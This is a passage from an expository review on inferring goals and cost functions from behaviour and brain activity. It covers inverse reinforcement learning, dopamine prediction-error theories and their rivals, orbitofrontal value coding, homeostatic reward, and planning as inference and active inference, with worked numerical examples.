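Defenders of optimality can also argue that the cost was incomplete because it omitted the effort of learning a new pattern. In the example with two muscles, the better pattern saves 100 units of effort on each push. If finding it takes 5,000 units of effort in failed attempts, someone who expects to make fewer than 50 pushes should keep the old one. The participants had used their real wrists for decades and the virtual wrist only briefly. Todorov (2004) defends optimality on longer timescales, arguing that evolution, learning and adaptation all tend to improve performance even if they haven't finished.

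This reply is reasonable as long as someone measures the cost of learning separately. It then predicts, for example, that people will stop using the useless muscle if they practise for long enough. If the cost of learning is instead chosen to make the observed behaviour optimal, the reply uses the same trick as giving the thermostat the cost (u + 0.5x)².

Effort is also hard to define. According to *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination*, Loeb (2012) held that a cost function makes sense in a nervous system only if it is based on subjective feelings. Researchers have since based cost functions on muscular effort, metabolic energy, comfort and mixtures of these, some adjusted to each person's traits, but the paper finds no consensus on which components to include.

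Another possibility is that effort costs exist partly to choose between equally good solutions. Two muscles can combine in many ways to produce a force of 10, and the task gives no reason to prefer one. Minimising the sum of the squares of their activity selects 5 and 5. Ritz, Leng and Shenhav (2021), in *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem*, suggest that mental effort costs may have the same origin, because there are also many ways to concentrate on a task. Someone who has just made a mistake can slow down, attend more to what matters or ignore distractions better. In one experiment they describe, tired participants were offered money for good performance. After errors, some concentrated on speed and others on accuracy. An observer can't tell from this whether they cared about different things or had different ideas about how to earn the money.

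### Goals and mistakes

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the inverse problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Given a policy and the transition probabilities, they looked for rewards under which the policy's action is at least as good as every alternative in every state. Many rewards always meet this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell favoured small rewards for which departing from the policy would reduce the expected total reward as much as possible.

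Their basic method assumes that the agent chooses well. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption and asked whether behaviour can reveal both what someone wants and how well they plan. Two designers could both build the thermostat with a gain of 0.5 for different reasons. The first knows how strong the heater is and wants to limit effort, with q/r at 0.5. The second doesn't care about effort and wants the room to reach its set point in one step, but believes the heater is twice as strong as it is. The two thermostats are identical, so their behaviour can't reveal which designer's goal and beliefs produced them.

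A new situation can separate these two designers. If the heater's actual strength doubles, the first will choose a gain of 0.37, and the second, if still wrong by the same factor, will choose 0.25. But this test works only because the example specifies the second designer's kind of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the planning can be flawed in any way, observing someone in every possible situation isn't enough to determine what they want. The same behaviour fits a perfect planner who wants to act exactly as they do, a planner who always picks the worst option for the opposite goal, and one who ignores goals and follows a fixed rule.

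Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help an observer find the true one, because absurd explanations are about as simple, and some are simpler. For example, the explanation that people want to do whatever they did needs no account of human error. To choose among the explanations, an observer needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and these cannot be inferred from the behaviour itself.

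In the wrist experiments, for example, people who kept using a useless muscle may have misjudged the virtual wrist, avoided the cost of learning, or followed a habit without weighing any costs. It would help to ask them, as developers of language models do when they ask people to compare outputs, but an observer would still have to decide how much to trust the answers.

People still routinely infer each other's goals from behaviour, because they share a good deal of knowledge about the mistakes people tend to make. They know, for example, that a driver who brakes at a green light probably misread it. The theorem rules out inferring costs from behaviour without such knowledge, which matters most for animals and brain areas whose typical mistakes nobody knows.

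### Costs inside the brain

In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) treat the claim that the brain optimises as a claim about mechanism. They point out that many processes can be viewed as optimisation, including the laws of physics, so the claim is not very informative by itself. They propose that neurons in a brain area change their connections to reduce some cost, that the brain can assign credit or blame to connections even through many layers, and that it has mechanisms to specify the cost for each area.

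These costs would differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops. An area that recognises faces might start with a crude inborn signal, such as two dots above a line, and later train on signals from areas that deal with social reward. A duckling stores an image of its parent, then uses it to set targets for learning other skills. On this view, evolution supplies a schedule of costs, each preparing the brain for the next.

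The wrist experiments are evidence against the idea that the brain recomputes the best muscle pattern whenever the limb changes. They are weaker evidence against the proposal by Marblestone and colleagues, in which cost functions act during learning. A trained network runs without computing the loss it was trained on, and a muscle habit could likewise have been learned by minimising a cost function that played no part in the movements de Rugy and colleagues recorded.

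If the brain has many costs, inferring them from behaviour becomes harder still. Suppose two areas each control a heater in the room, with outputs u₁ and u₂. The first minimises the next squared deviation plus u₁², and the second minimises the next squared deviation plus u₂². When the room is ten degrees too warm, each area's best response to the other is to remove a third of the deviation. To an observer, the pair behaves exactly as if it minimised the next squared deviation plus u₁² + u₂². Neither area has that cost, and it isn't the sum of their costs either, because the sum would count the squared deviation twice.

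Brain recordings could supply evidence that behaviour alone lacks. In *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) propose models that cover brain, body and environment in one loop and treat the brain as a controller with hidden objectives. They deliberately revive the vocabulary of Wiener and Ashby. They also say that the idea that actions serve such objectives is a modelling assumption, and note that biologists dispute the role of such norms.

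Their plan has three stages. A large transformer first learns to fill in missing parts of recordings from many animals and laboratories. Researchers then use its output to train a state-space model that must both match the recordings and control a simulated body. Finally, they train a version whose parts correspond to brain areas or cell types. The second stage is needed because a model can predict recordings well without being able to generate behaviour. According to Park and colleagues, learning purely by trial and error in a simulation also fails to produce natural behaviour, because nobody knows which rewards to use.

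The 2026 paper proposes a research programme and does not report a recovered cost function. As evidence that the approach can work, it cites earlier studies that inferred both a system's dynamics and its objectives from partial observations. In a 2020 study, Minhae Kwon and colleagues assumed that an animal acts rationally on its own, possibly mistaken, model of the world, and then fitted the model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann say an assumption of this kind is necessary. A researcher using this one would classify the second designer correctly but would misinterpret an animal that understands the world and plans badly.

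Park and colleagues expect that several explanations will often fit all the available data, and recommend choosing the next experiment to distinguish between them. They think recordings from areas believed to encode goals would be especially useful. With the thermostats, one could check the two designers' notes for a penalty on effort or a wrong figure for the heater. Neural recordings have no such labels, so a neuroscientist first needs a reason to call one pattern of activity a cost and another a prediction.

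## Reward and value signals in the brain

The best-known example of brain activity interpreted as a prediction error is the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These neurons release dopamine across wide areas of the brain. Since the 1990s, the leading theory has been that brief changes in their firing represent the temporal-difference error, which learning programs use to correct their predictions of future reward.

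### From the juice to the light

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this error with recordings from monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and a monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its usual rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

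In the notation of the 1997 paper, the error is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

This is the bracketed term in the update rule given earlier, with moments in time in place of states. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, the four observations fit the equation as follows:

| Moment | r(t) | V(t+1) | V(t) | Error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
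| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Usual rate |
| No juice, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

The burst at the light comes from the rise in the prediction, since the monkey can't foresee when the light will come on. When the juice arrives, V(t) cancels r(t). When the juice is missing, r(t) is zero, which leaves a negative error. A neuron that signalled reward would have kept responding to the juice, and one that signalled V would have stayed active from the light until the juice.

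Dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward, which looks more like V than like an error. To test which of the two it signals, HyungGoo Kim and colleagues (2020) suddenly moved mice forward along a virtual corridor. Dopamine activity jumped briefly instead of settling at a higher level, as expected if it signals the change in V. In *Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum* (2011), Klein-Flügge, Hunt and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that activity in the midbrain fitted the prediction-error theory. Activity in the ventral striatum, a main target of dopamine neurons, reflected the timing of rewards but not their size.

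The weakest part of the 1997 model is how it represents time. To predict juice at a particular moment, it needs a separate signal, with its own weight, for every delay after the light. Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents such delays. They also mentioned a test in which the juice came half a second early or late. The burst returned in both cases, but activity dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. The simplest version of the model predicts a dip after early juice too, because it still predicts juice at the usual time. The model would avoid this error only if early juice cancelled the rest of the prediction.

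The dopamine neurons responded in the same way to juice and to a morsel of apple. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. But the signal may carry more detail than they thought. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) reported in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that the combined activity of several dopamine neurons also shows what was unexpected about an event.

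### Neurons with different predictions

Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing can rise much further than it can fall. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) showed that, because of this asymmetry, positive and negative prediction errors do not cancel when recordings are averaged over trials in which rewards arrive by chance. The average firing then seems to ramp up before the reward, a pattern other researchers had interpreted as a signal of uncertainty.

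A more substantial revision lets neurons differ in how fast they learn from positive errors relative to negative ones. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 1 or 9. A neuron that learns equally fast from both kinds of error will settle on a prediction of 5. One that learns three times as fast from positive errors will settle on 7, where three times the gap to 9 equals the gap to 1. One with the opposite bias will settle on 3. A reward of 6 should then cause a burst in the neurons that predict 3 and 5 and a dip in the one that predicts 7. Together, these predictions describe the spread of possible rewards, whereas a single average can't distinguish this gamble from a guaranteed reward of 5.

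Will Dabney and colleagues tested this in 2020 on recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Neurons differed in the amount at which their firing changed from a dip to a burst, and the team could roughly reconstruct the range of amounts on offer from these differences. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) found a similar diversity in monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, an area at the front of the brain. The neurons there also differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. These findings are consistent with the error theory if its single V is replaced with many, but the reward on each trial is still one number.

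### Learning backward from the reward

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues published a rival theory, called ANCCR, in which dopamine signals how strongly events are causally associated, not a prediction error (*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, 2026). In this theory, an animal learns mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it, rather than by learning what follows a cue. Suppose a light comes on 100 times, and juice follows it 50 times and never comes otherwise. The chance of juice after the light is 0.5, but the chance that the light came before any given juice is 1. The animal learns the second number and works out the first from it with Bayes' rule. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the memory of earlier events in ANCCR also fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

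This signal often resembles a prediction error, so the 1997 observations do little to distinguish the theories. Jeong's team therefore gave mice drops of sugar water at random times, without any cue, and measured dopamine release. The response grew with experience, whereas a prediction error should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Defenders of the error theory could reply that mice new to sugar water take time to learn how good it is, in which case r itself was growing.

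Other evidence favours the error theory. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, each pass moved the prediction back by one state, so the dopamine response should move back gradually from the reward to the cue. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues observed this gradual shift in mice in 2022. Some versions of temporal-difference learning update many earlier states at once and predict no gradual shift, so failing to find one doesn't refute the theory.

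Researchers have also tried to distinguish between the theories by giving extra rewards. If 50 more drops of juice arrive without the light, only half of all drops now follow the light, so a backward-looking animal should weaken its association. A tone before the extra drops should make no difference, because the light still precedes only half of the total. The error theory predicts that extra drops weaken the association more when they come without a cue than when they follow a tone. Drops without a cue raise the animal's expectations while it waits, so the light raises them less, but drops after a tone leave those expectations low. Qian and colleagues found that rewards without a cue weakened the association more.

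*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls their conclusion premature. If two cues lead to the same reward, animals may start to treat them as alike. Every reward then still follows some cue, which would protect the association with the light. This could explain the result, but testing it would require an independent measure of how similar the cues seem to the animals.

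*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) found that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in proportion to the time between them. In an hour, they learn about as much from six rewards ten minutes apart as from 60 rewards a minute apart. This held over a 20-fold range in the number of rewards. It is the most difficult result for the standard error theory to explain. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the temporal-difference rule would bring the prediction to 99.8 per cent of its final value after 60 rewards but only to 47 per cent after six.

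The backward-looking theory derives this proportionality from Bayes' rule. One can add a spacing-dependent learning rate to the temporal-difference rule, but it does not follow from that rule. The result therefore counts against the usual assumption that animals learn trial by trial, and less directly against the idea that dopamine is an error signal.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) tested whether a neural circuit performs the subtraction in the equation, γV(t+1) − V(t). In mice that had learned no task, the experiments used light to stimulate neurons in the striatum that influence dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons responded largely to changes in this input rather than to its level, as the subtraction requires. This is good evidence that the circuit can compute the error, but it doesn't explain the effect of spacing.

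### Choosing without values

Many neuroscientists also assume that the brain chooses between options as different as an orange, a sum of money and an afternoon off by valuing them all on one common scale and picking the highest. They usually place this scale in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain may be able to compute such values but doesn't normally use them to choose. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item, which corresponds to r in the equation, not V.

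There is a good deal of evidence for such values. According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, when monkeys choose between juices, some orbitofrontal neurons track the value of one juice on offer, some track which juice the monkey chooses, and some track the value of the chosen juice. Electrical stimulation of the area can bias or disrupt the choice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) cites experiments in which neurons responded less to an odour after the animal had drunk its fill of the juice paired with it. Research described in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) found that, in people, one part of this region tracks the rate at which they trade money for a look at attractive faces.

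Hayden and Niv object that many other things vary with value, including attention, arousal and the vigour of a movement. In an experiment with only three juices, a neuron that merely helps to identify the juice may happen to fire most for the best one. The 1999 study that first reported value neurons in this area also found that they responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A common scale should give the reward the same value in both cases. The neurons may be adjusting their limited range of firing to the rewards on offer, and some later studies found more stable responses. But if a signal already reflects the comparison between rewards, it can't be the input to that comparison.

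Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether neurons encode amounts on a common scale. If they do, two pictures that each signal 0.05 millilitres of juice should together produce the same response as one picture that signals 0.10. The monkey must never have seen the two pictures together, since otherwise it could have learned the pair as a separate item. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, nobody had tried this.

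Experiments that inactivate the orbitofrontal cortex give conflicting results, as *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no effect from inactivating the medial part, whereas Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to comparing values. Miller, Botvinick and Brody propose a compromise in *Value Representations in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Drive Learning, not Choice*. If they are right, recordings can show real value signals in an area that an animal doesn't need for choosing.

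An animal can also learn to choose well without storing the value of each option. In the actor-critic method of reinforcement learning, a critic learns the value of states and computes errors, and an actor uses the errors to strengthen or weaken its tendency to take each action. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but its tendencies do not show that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

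Hayden and Niv support this view with an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options won money more often and, separately, which of two others lost money less often. When they later chose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to choose the losing one, even though its average payoff was lower. They had learned to prefer it to the option it was first paired with. Values would also explain this if people stored them relative to each pair's average, so the result mainly counts against values on one absolute scale.

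Even an actor without values learns from a reward that is a single number. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that reinforcement learning assumes such a common currency whenever it adds up different kinds of reward.

### Habits from repetition

*Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) presents a model in which taking an action in a situation strengthens the tendency to take it there again, whatever the result. If each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full strength, 20 repetitions bring a habit from zero to 88 per cent, whether each one earned a penny or a pound. Reward still affects habits indirectly, because a separate goal-directed system uses it to decide which actions the person repeats.

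The more common account in reinforcement learning is that a habit is a stored action value. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* points out that this account and the value-free account both explain the classic evidence that well-trained animals keep working for a food after it has lost its worth. The animals could be relying on an outdated value or repeating the action without using any value. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter has to vary repetition and reward independently.

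Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) studied habits in people in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, after publishing their plan. Choosing an option more often during training made the habit stronger, and this kind of habit was only weakly related to value-based measures of habit. The result supports repetition as one source of habits but doesn't rule out a contribution from value.

### Reward as a return to balance

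All these theories take a measured reward as given, but the natural environment doesn't provide animals with one. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox. The taste of an apple, for example, is only another sensation until the animal evaluates it.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the body's needs. The state includes quantities such as energy and water, much like Ashby's essential variables, and each has a set point. Let D be the body's distance from its set points. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces D:

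r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1)

Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 30. The same meal is then rewarding, neutral or aversive depending on the animal's need:

| Energy before | Energy after | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| 85 | 115 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 95 | 125 | 5 | 25 | −20 |

The theory also explains why an animal with several needs prefers water when it is thirsty. If the animal lacks 30 units of food and 40 of water, its straight-line distance from the set points is 50. Eating 30 units of food cuts this to 40, for a reward of 10, while drinking 30 units of water cuts it to 31.6, for a reward of 18.4. Taking both cuts it to 10, for a reward of 40, more than the two separate rewards combined.

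Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. Adding up the discounted rewards shows why:

total reward = D(0) − (1 − γ) [ D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + … ]

The animal can't change D(0), so to maximise its reward it has to minimise a discounted sum of distances. This sum is a cost function over states, like the one for the room but without a penalty on effort. The equivalence requires discounting. If γ were 1, an animal that starved for a week and then recovered would score the same as one that stayed well fed. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals discount later rewards.

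Dopamine recordings give the theory some support. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies it to salt, whose taste affects dopamine differently when an animal lacks sodium. Older experiments are harder to reconcile with a theory of need. Juechems and Summerfield mention animals that kept eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and others that drank saccharin solution, which contains no nutrients. Keramati and Gutkin's model can explain the saccharin drinking because animals in the model estimate from taste how much a food will reduce their need, and saccharin tastes like sugar. But people also eat dessert when they know they are full, and Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour.

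Fixed set points are another difficulty. *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of dodgeball. At rest, a reflex slows the heart when blood pressure rises, but a player's heart rate and blood pressure both have to rise to supply the muscles. The brain prepares for such needs before they arise. Many bodily quantities can also vary freely within a range, which is closer to Ashby's limits than to a set point. Sennesh and colleagues suggest that the brain estimates how efficiently the body is working, and that this estimate could guide action without a separate reward system.

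Juechems and Summerfield extend set points beyond the body, to goals such as financial security or becoming a lawyer. In one of their experiments, people managed a virtual zoo whose earnings depended on the number of lions or elephants, whichever was smaller. Activity in a region at the front of the brain tracked how much each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. This is consistent with the brain measuring progress towards several goals at once, but the payment rule gave people a reason to keep the numbers equal, and both animals were a means of earning money.

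Set points for food and water are probably innate, but nobody is born wanting to climb a particular mountain. Explaining such goals by the reward they bring is circular in the way de Font Reaulx described. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that bodily needs may lead to simple goals and these to more complex ones, and that other goals come from friends and advertisers. They admit that they don't know how people arrive at their goals, but suspect that the process is partly arbitrary.

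## Describing goals as probabilities instead of costs

Most of the theories so far describe a goal by a set point, a cost or a reward. A goal can also take the form of a probability, with a high probability for the outcomes an agent should bring about and a low one for those it should avoid. The conversion is

cost = −ln(probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. An outcome with a probability of 0.5 has a cost of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a cost of 4.6. The logarithm is needed because costs add up over time, while the probabilities of independent events multiply. The room's squared deviation, for example, is the cost that this formula gives for a bell curve centred on the set point, apart from a constant.

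The conversion works in both directions, so by itself it doesn't change what an agent should do. Control theorists have used it to turn some planning problems into problems of statistical inference. Some neuroscientists have drawn the stronger conclusion that a theory of behaviour doesn't need costs or rewards.

### Reward against a default

Suppose an agent has a default policy, which gives the probability q(i) of each option i if the agent makes no effort to choose. It can switch to other probabilities p(i), but pays for the difference. The usual measure of that difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

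D(p, q) = sum over i of p(i) ln[p(i)/q(i)]

This is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. With r(i) for the reward of each option and b for the price of departing from the default, the agent should maximise

expected reward − b × D(p, q)

To find the best p, define

p*(i) = q(i) exp(r(i)/b) / Z

where Z is the sum of q(i) exp(r(i)/b) over all options and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(i) and substituting it into the objective leaves

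b ln Z − b × D(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only if p equals p*. The best policy is therefore the default multiplied by exp(reward/b), rescaled to add up to 1.

For example, suppose two options have default probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, and b = 0.5. The first option's weight stays at 0.9 and the second's becomes 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74, so the second option's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.74/1.64 = 0.45.

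| Policy | Probability of second option | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Best policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always the second option | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

If b were 0.1, the agent would choose the second option more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if an option's default probability is zero, the agent will never choose it, however large the reward.

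### Planning as inference

This result also holds for whole sequences of states. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, studied a class of control problems that Todorov had introduced in 2007. In these problems the default is the plant's free dynamics, meaning its behaviour without control. The optimal distribution over paths is the free distribution multiplied by exp(−cost) and rescaled.

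In one example from Kappen and colleagues, four blocks are stacked in a tower at position 1 of a ring of four positions. One block can move to a neighbouring position at each step, and the tower should stand at position 3 after eight steps. Kappen and colleagues treated this final state as if they had already observed it, then calculated which moves were probable given that ending. The first block is equally likely to go left or right, because both routes to position 3 are the same length. The most probable plan spreads the blocks out, one to a position, and then rebuilds the tower. But exact calculations soon become too large. With four blocks, six positions and eleven steps, the calculation needed about 15 gigabytes of memory.

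Todorov had found that Bellman's equation becomes much simpler in such problems. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* gives a short derivation. If z(s) stands for exp(V(s)/b), then

z(s) = exp(r(s)/b) × (average of z over the next states under the default)

The maximum over actions is gone and z enters linearly, so standard methods for linear equations can solve it.

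The exact solution needs strong assumptions. The cost must split into a part that depends on the state and a penalty for departing from the free dynamics, and the controller must be able to choose the probabilities of the next states directly. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* points out that the best transition probabilities don't in general give an exact solution for the actions that would produce them. In the continuous version in *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning*, the dynamics must be linear in the action, and noise must enter through the same channel as the control. Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014), in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, found the method of limited direct use for continuous systems such as robots, so they first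 reduced the robot's state to a few discrete states.

In the room with draughts, if the draughts have a variance of v, the divergence between a room that the controller heats by u degrees and one that it leaves alone is u²/(2v). The regulator's penalty on squared effort is therefore a divergence from doing nothing, but its size now depends on the noise. With one heater, a designer can still choose any trade-off between effort and temperature by rescaling the penalty on temperature. With two heaters, the one with noisier output carries a smaller penalty for the same heating, even if both burn the same fuel.

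Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, applies the idea to ordinary Markov decision processes. He gives each step a variable that is either "optimal" or not, and sets the probability of "optimal" to exp(reward), after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. The agent then infers which actions it probably took, given that every step was optimal. (*What is value*, an earlier paper by defenders of active inference, traces a similar approach back to Cooper and Shachter.) The discount factor also becomes a probability, since a factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance at each step of entering a state after which there is no more reward.

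If the plant's dynamics involve chance, this inference favours reckless actions. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, and a gamble brings 0 or −100 with equal probability, for an expected reward of −50. But the probability of "optimal" is 0.37 for the safe action and 0.5 for the gamble, so an agent that assumes success will infer that it probably gambled. In Kappen's problems the gamble would be the right choice, because the controller could incur a penalty of 0.69 to make the good outcome practically certain, but here the agent can't change the odds. Levine corrects the error by holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the policy vary. The gamble is then valued at its expected reward of −50, and the agent chooses the safe action almost every time.

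### Active inference, step by step

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference, which describes both perception and action as inference. It starts with a generative model, which gives the probability of each hidden state x and of each observation o given that state. Suppose a window is open with probability 0.2, and a person in the room feels a draught with probability 0.9 if it is open and 0.1 if it is closed. The probability of a draught is 0.26, and its surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35.

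The next step is to infer the state from the observation by choosing a belief Q(x) that minimises the variational free energy:

F = average over Q of [ ln Q(x) − ln p(o, x) ]

F equals the surprise plus the divergence of Q from the correct belief under Bayes' rule, so it can't fall below the surprise. If the person feels a draught but still gives an open window a probability of 0.2, F is 1.86. Changing that probability to the correct value, 0.69, lowers F to 1.35. After that, only an action can reduce F further, such as closing the window to stop the draught, since feeling no draught has a surprise of 0.30.

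To plan ahead, the agent also needs preferences. Active inference writes them as a second probability distribution over observations, here p̃(o), in which the observations the agent wants are likely. It then scores each possible plan by its expected free energy:

G = average of [ −ln p̃(o) ] − expected information gain

The first term measures how improbable the predicted observations are under the preferences. The second measures how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs. The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G). This is the rule from the worked example, with equal defaults and −G in place of the reward. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) describes G as a trade-off between "expected cost" and expected information gain.

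The free energy principle is broader than active inference, which is a more specific theory of how an agent perceives and chooses, so an engineer can use active inference without accepting the principle. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, calls the principle a general mathematical theory of systems that maintain a separation from their environment. The argument starts with a system whose random dynamics have settled into a steady statistical pattern. A boundary of sensory and active states, called a Markov blanket, separates the inside from the outside. Under further assumptions, one can describe the inside as minimising free energy, as if it were inferring what lies outside. Similarly, the result by Virgo and colleagues lets an observer assign beliefs to a thermostat.

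### Does this remove the cost function?

In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2012) ask whether adaptive behaviour needs reward at all, and say their account doesn't use the reward or cost functions of reinforcement learning and optimal control. They argue that an agent is defined by the states it tends to occupy. A fish is usually in water, so being out of water is surprising for it. The agent doesn't have to learn which states are surprising, and it acts to reach the states it expects. They conclude that the policies of optimal control are prior beliefs about how states will change.

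The simplest objection is that p̃ is a reward under another name. Given any reward function, a designer can set p̃(o) proportional to exp(reward), as long as exp(reward) has a finite total over all outcomes, and ln p̃ then equals the reward plus a constant. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a sympathetic review, describes the first term of G as the log-probability of outcomes under a preferred distribution, "or rewards". If G contained only this term, the best plan under G would always be the one a reward maximiser would choose.

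The objection applies to only part of G. Suppose a person's preferred distribution is 70 per cent tea and 30 per cent coffee. One machine always makes tea, another makes tea 70 per cent of the time and coffee otherwise, and the person can always tell which drink has come. For the first machine, G is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. For the second, the two terms cancel and G is zero, so active inference prefers the second machine to constant tea or constant coffee. No fixed rewards for the two drinks could produce this preference, because the expected reward of a mixture can't be higher than the reward of the better drink. Active inference therefore makes different predictions from ordinary reward maximisation, but it does so by adding a second objective to the relabelled reward.

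The claim that costs are unnecessary depends more on where p̃ comes from. For body temperature, Friston and Ao have a reasonable answer, since an animal dies if its temperature leaves a certain range. This answer is close to Ashby's idea of essential variables. But the states an agent usually occupies are not always the ones it wants. Someone who has had back pain for thirty years has good reason to expect more of it, yet still goes to the doctor. A defender can say that the relevant expectation comes from the species or from a healthier model of the self, but then something other than the person's usual states determines the preference.

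### The regulator rewritten

Baltieri and Buckley (2022), in *On Kalman-Bucy filters, linear quadratic control and active inference*, compare active inference with the standard combination of a Kalman filter and a linear-quadratic regulator. In active inference, the target is a constant input to the generative model, with "values assigned by us", instead of part of the cost. This input biases the estimate towards the desired state.

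In a simplified version of the room, suppose the agent expects the room to be at its set point and trusts this expectation as much as it trusts the thermometer. If the thermometer reads ten degrees above the set point, the agent estimates that the room is five degrees above it. The agent keeps turning the heating down until the reading matches its estimate, which happens only at the set point. It therefore adds up errors over time, like the integral controller that cancelled the effect of the open window. Unlike the Kalman filter, it doesn't need a copy of its own commands.

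In active inference, the precision of the observations (the inverse of their noise variance) replaces the regulator's weight on effort in determining how strongly the agent acts. To save fuel, the owner would have to tell the agent that its thermometer is less reliable than it is. This is possible because, as Baltieri and Buckley note, the variances in the generative model need not match the real ones. But it mixes the owner's preference with a fact about the thermometer, whereas the standard design keeps the two in separate modules.

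Baltieri and Buckley also found that active inference doesn't compute the best filter and regulator gains, and in practice uses learning rates instead. They therefore give no reason to expect it to beat the standard controller on linear problems when the standard assumptions hold. Its advantage is that it copes with forces the model omits.

### Is the search for information derived?

Defenders of active inference often present the information term as its main advantage, because many reinforcement learning programs explore only if their designers add a bonus for it. Suppose a room is ten degrees too warm and the agent controls it with the worn dial from the discussion of dual control, which may work in either direction. The dial moves only in whole degrees, and the preferred temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two degrees. Looking one step ahead, turning the dial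 by one degree raises the first term of G from 12.5 to 12.6, but the agent gains ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information, so it tests the dial. With a standard deviation of half a degree, the agent would not test the dial, because doing so would raise the first term by 2.

The designer thus sets how much weight the agent gives to information by choosing how sharp the preferences are. Bellman's equation with beliefs doesn't need such a weight, because it counts the later benefit of knowing how the dial works. It also gives no value to useless facts. An agent that minimises G, by contrast, will accept outcomes that score up to 0.69 worse on its preferences to see which side of a hidden coin is up, even if nothing it prefers depends on the coin.

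Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked whether the information term follows from minimising free energy in the future. They took the ordinary variational free energy, applied it to a future time and averaged over the possible observations. The result is G plus the expected information gain. They conclude that the information term is in G "by construction", because the definition of G subtracts that gain.

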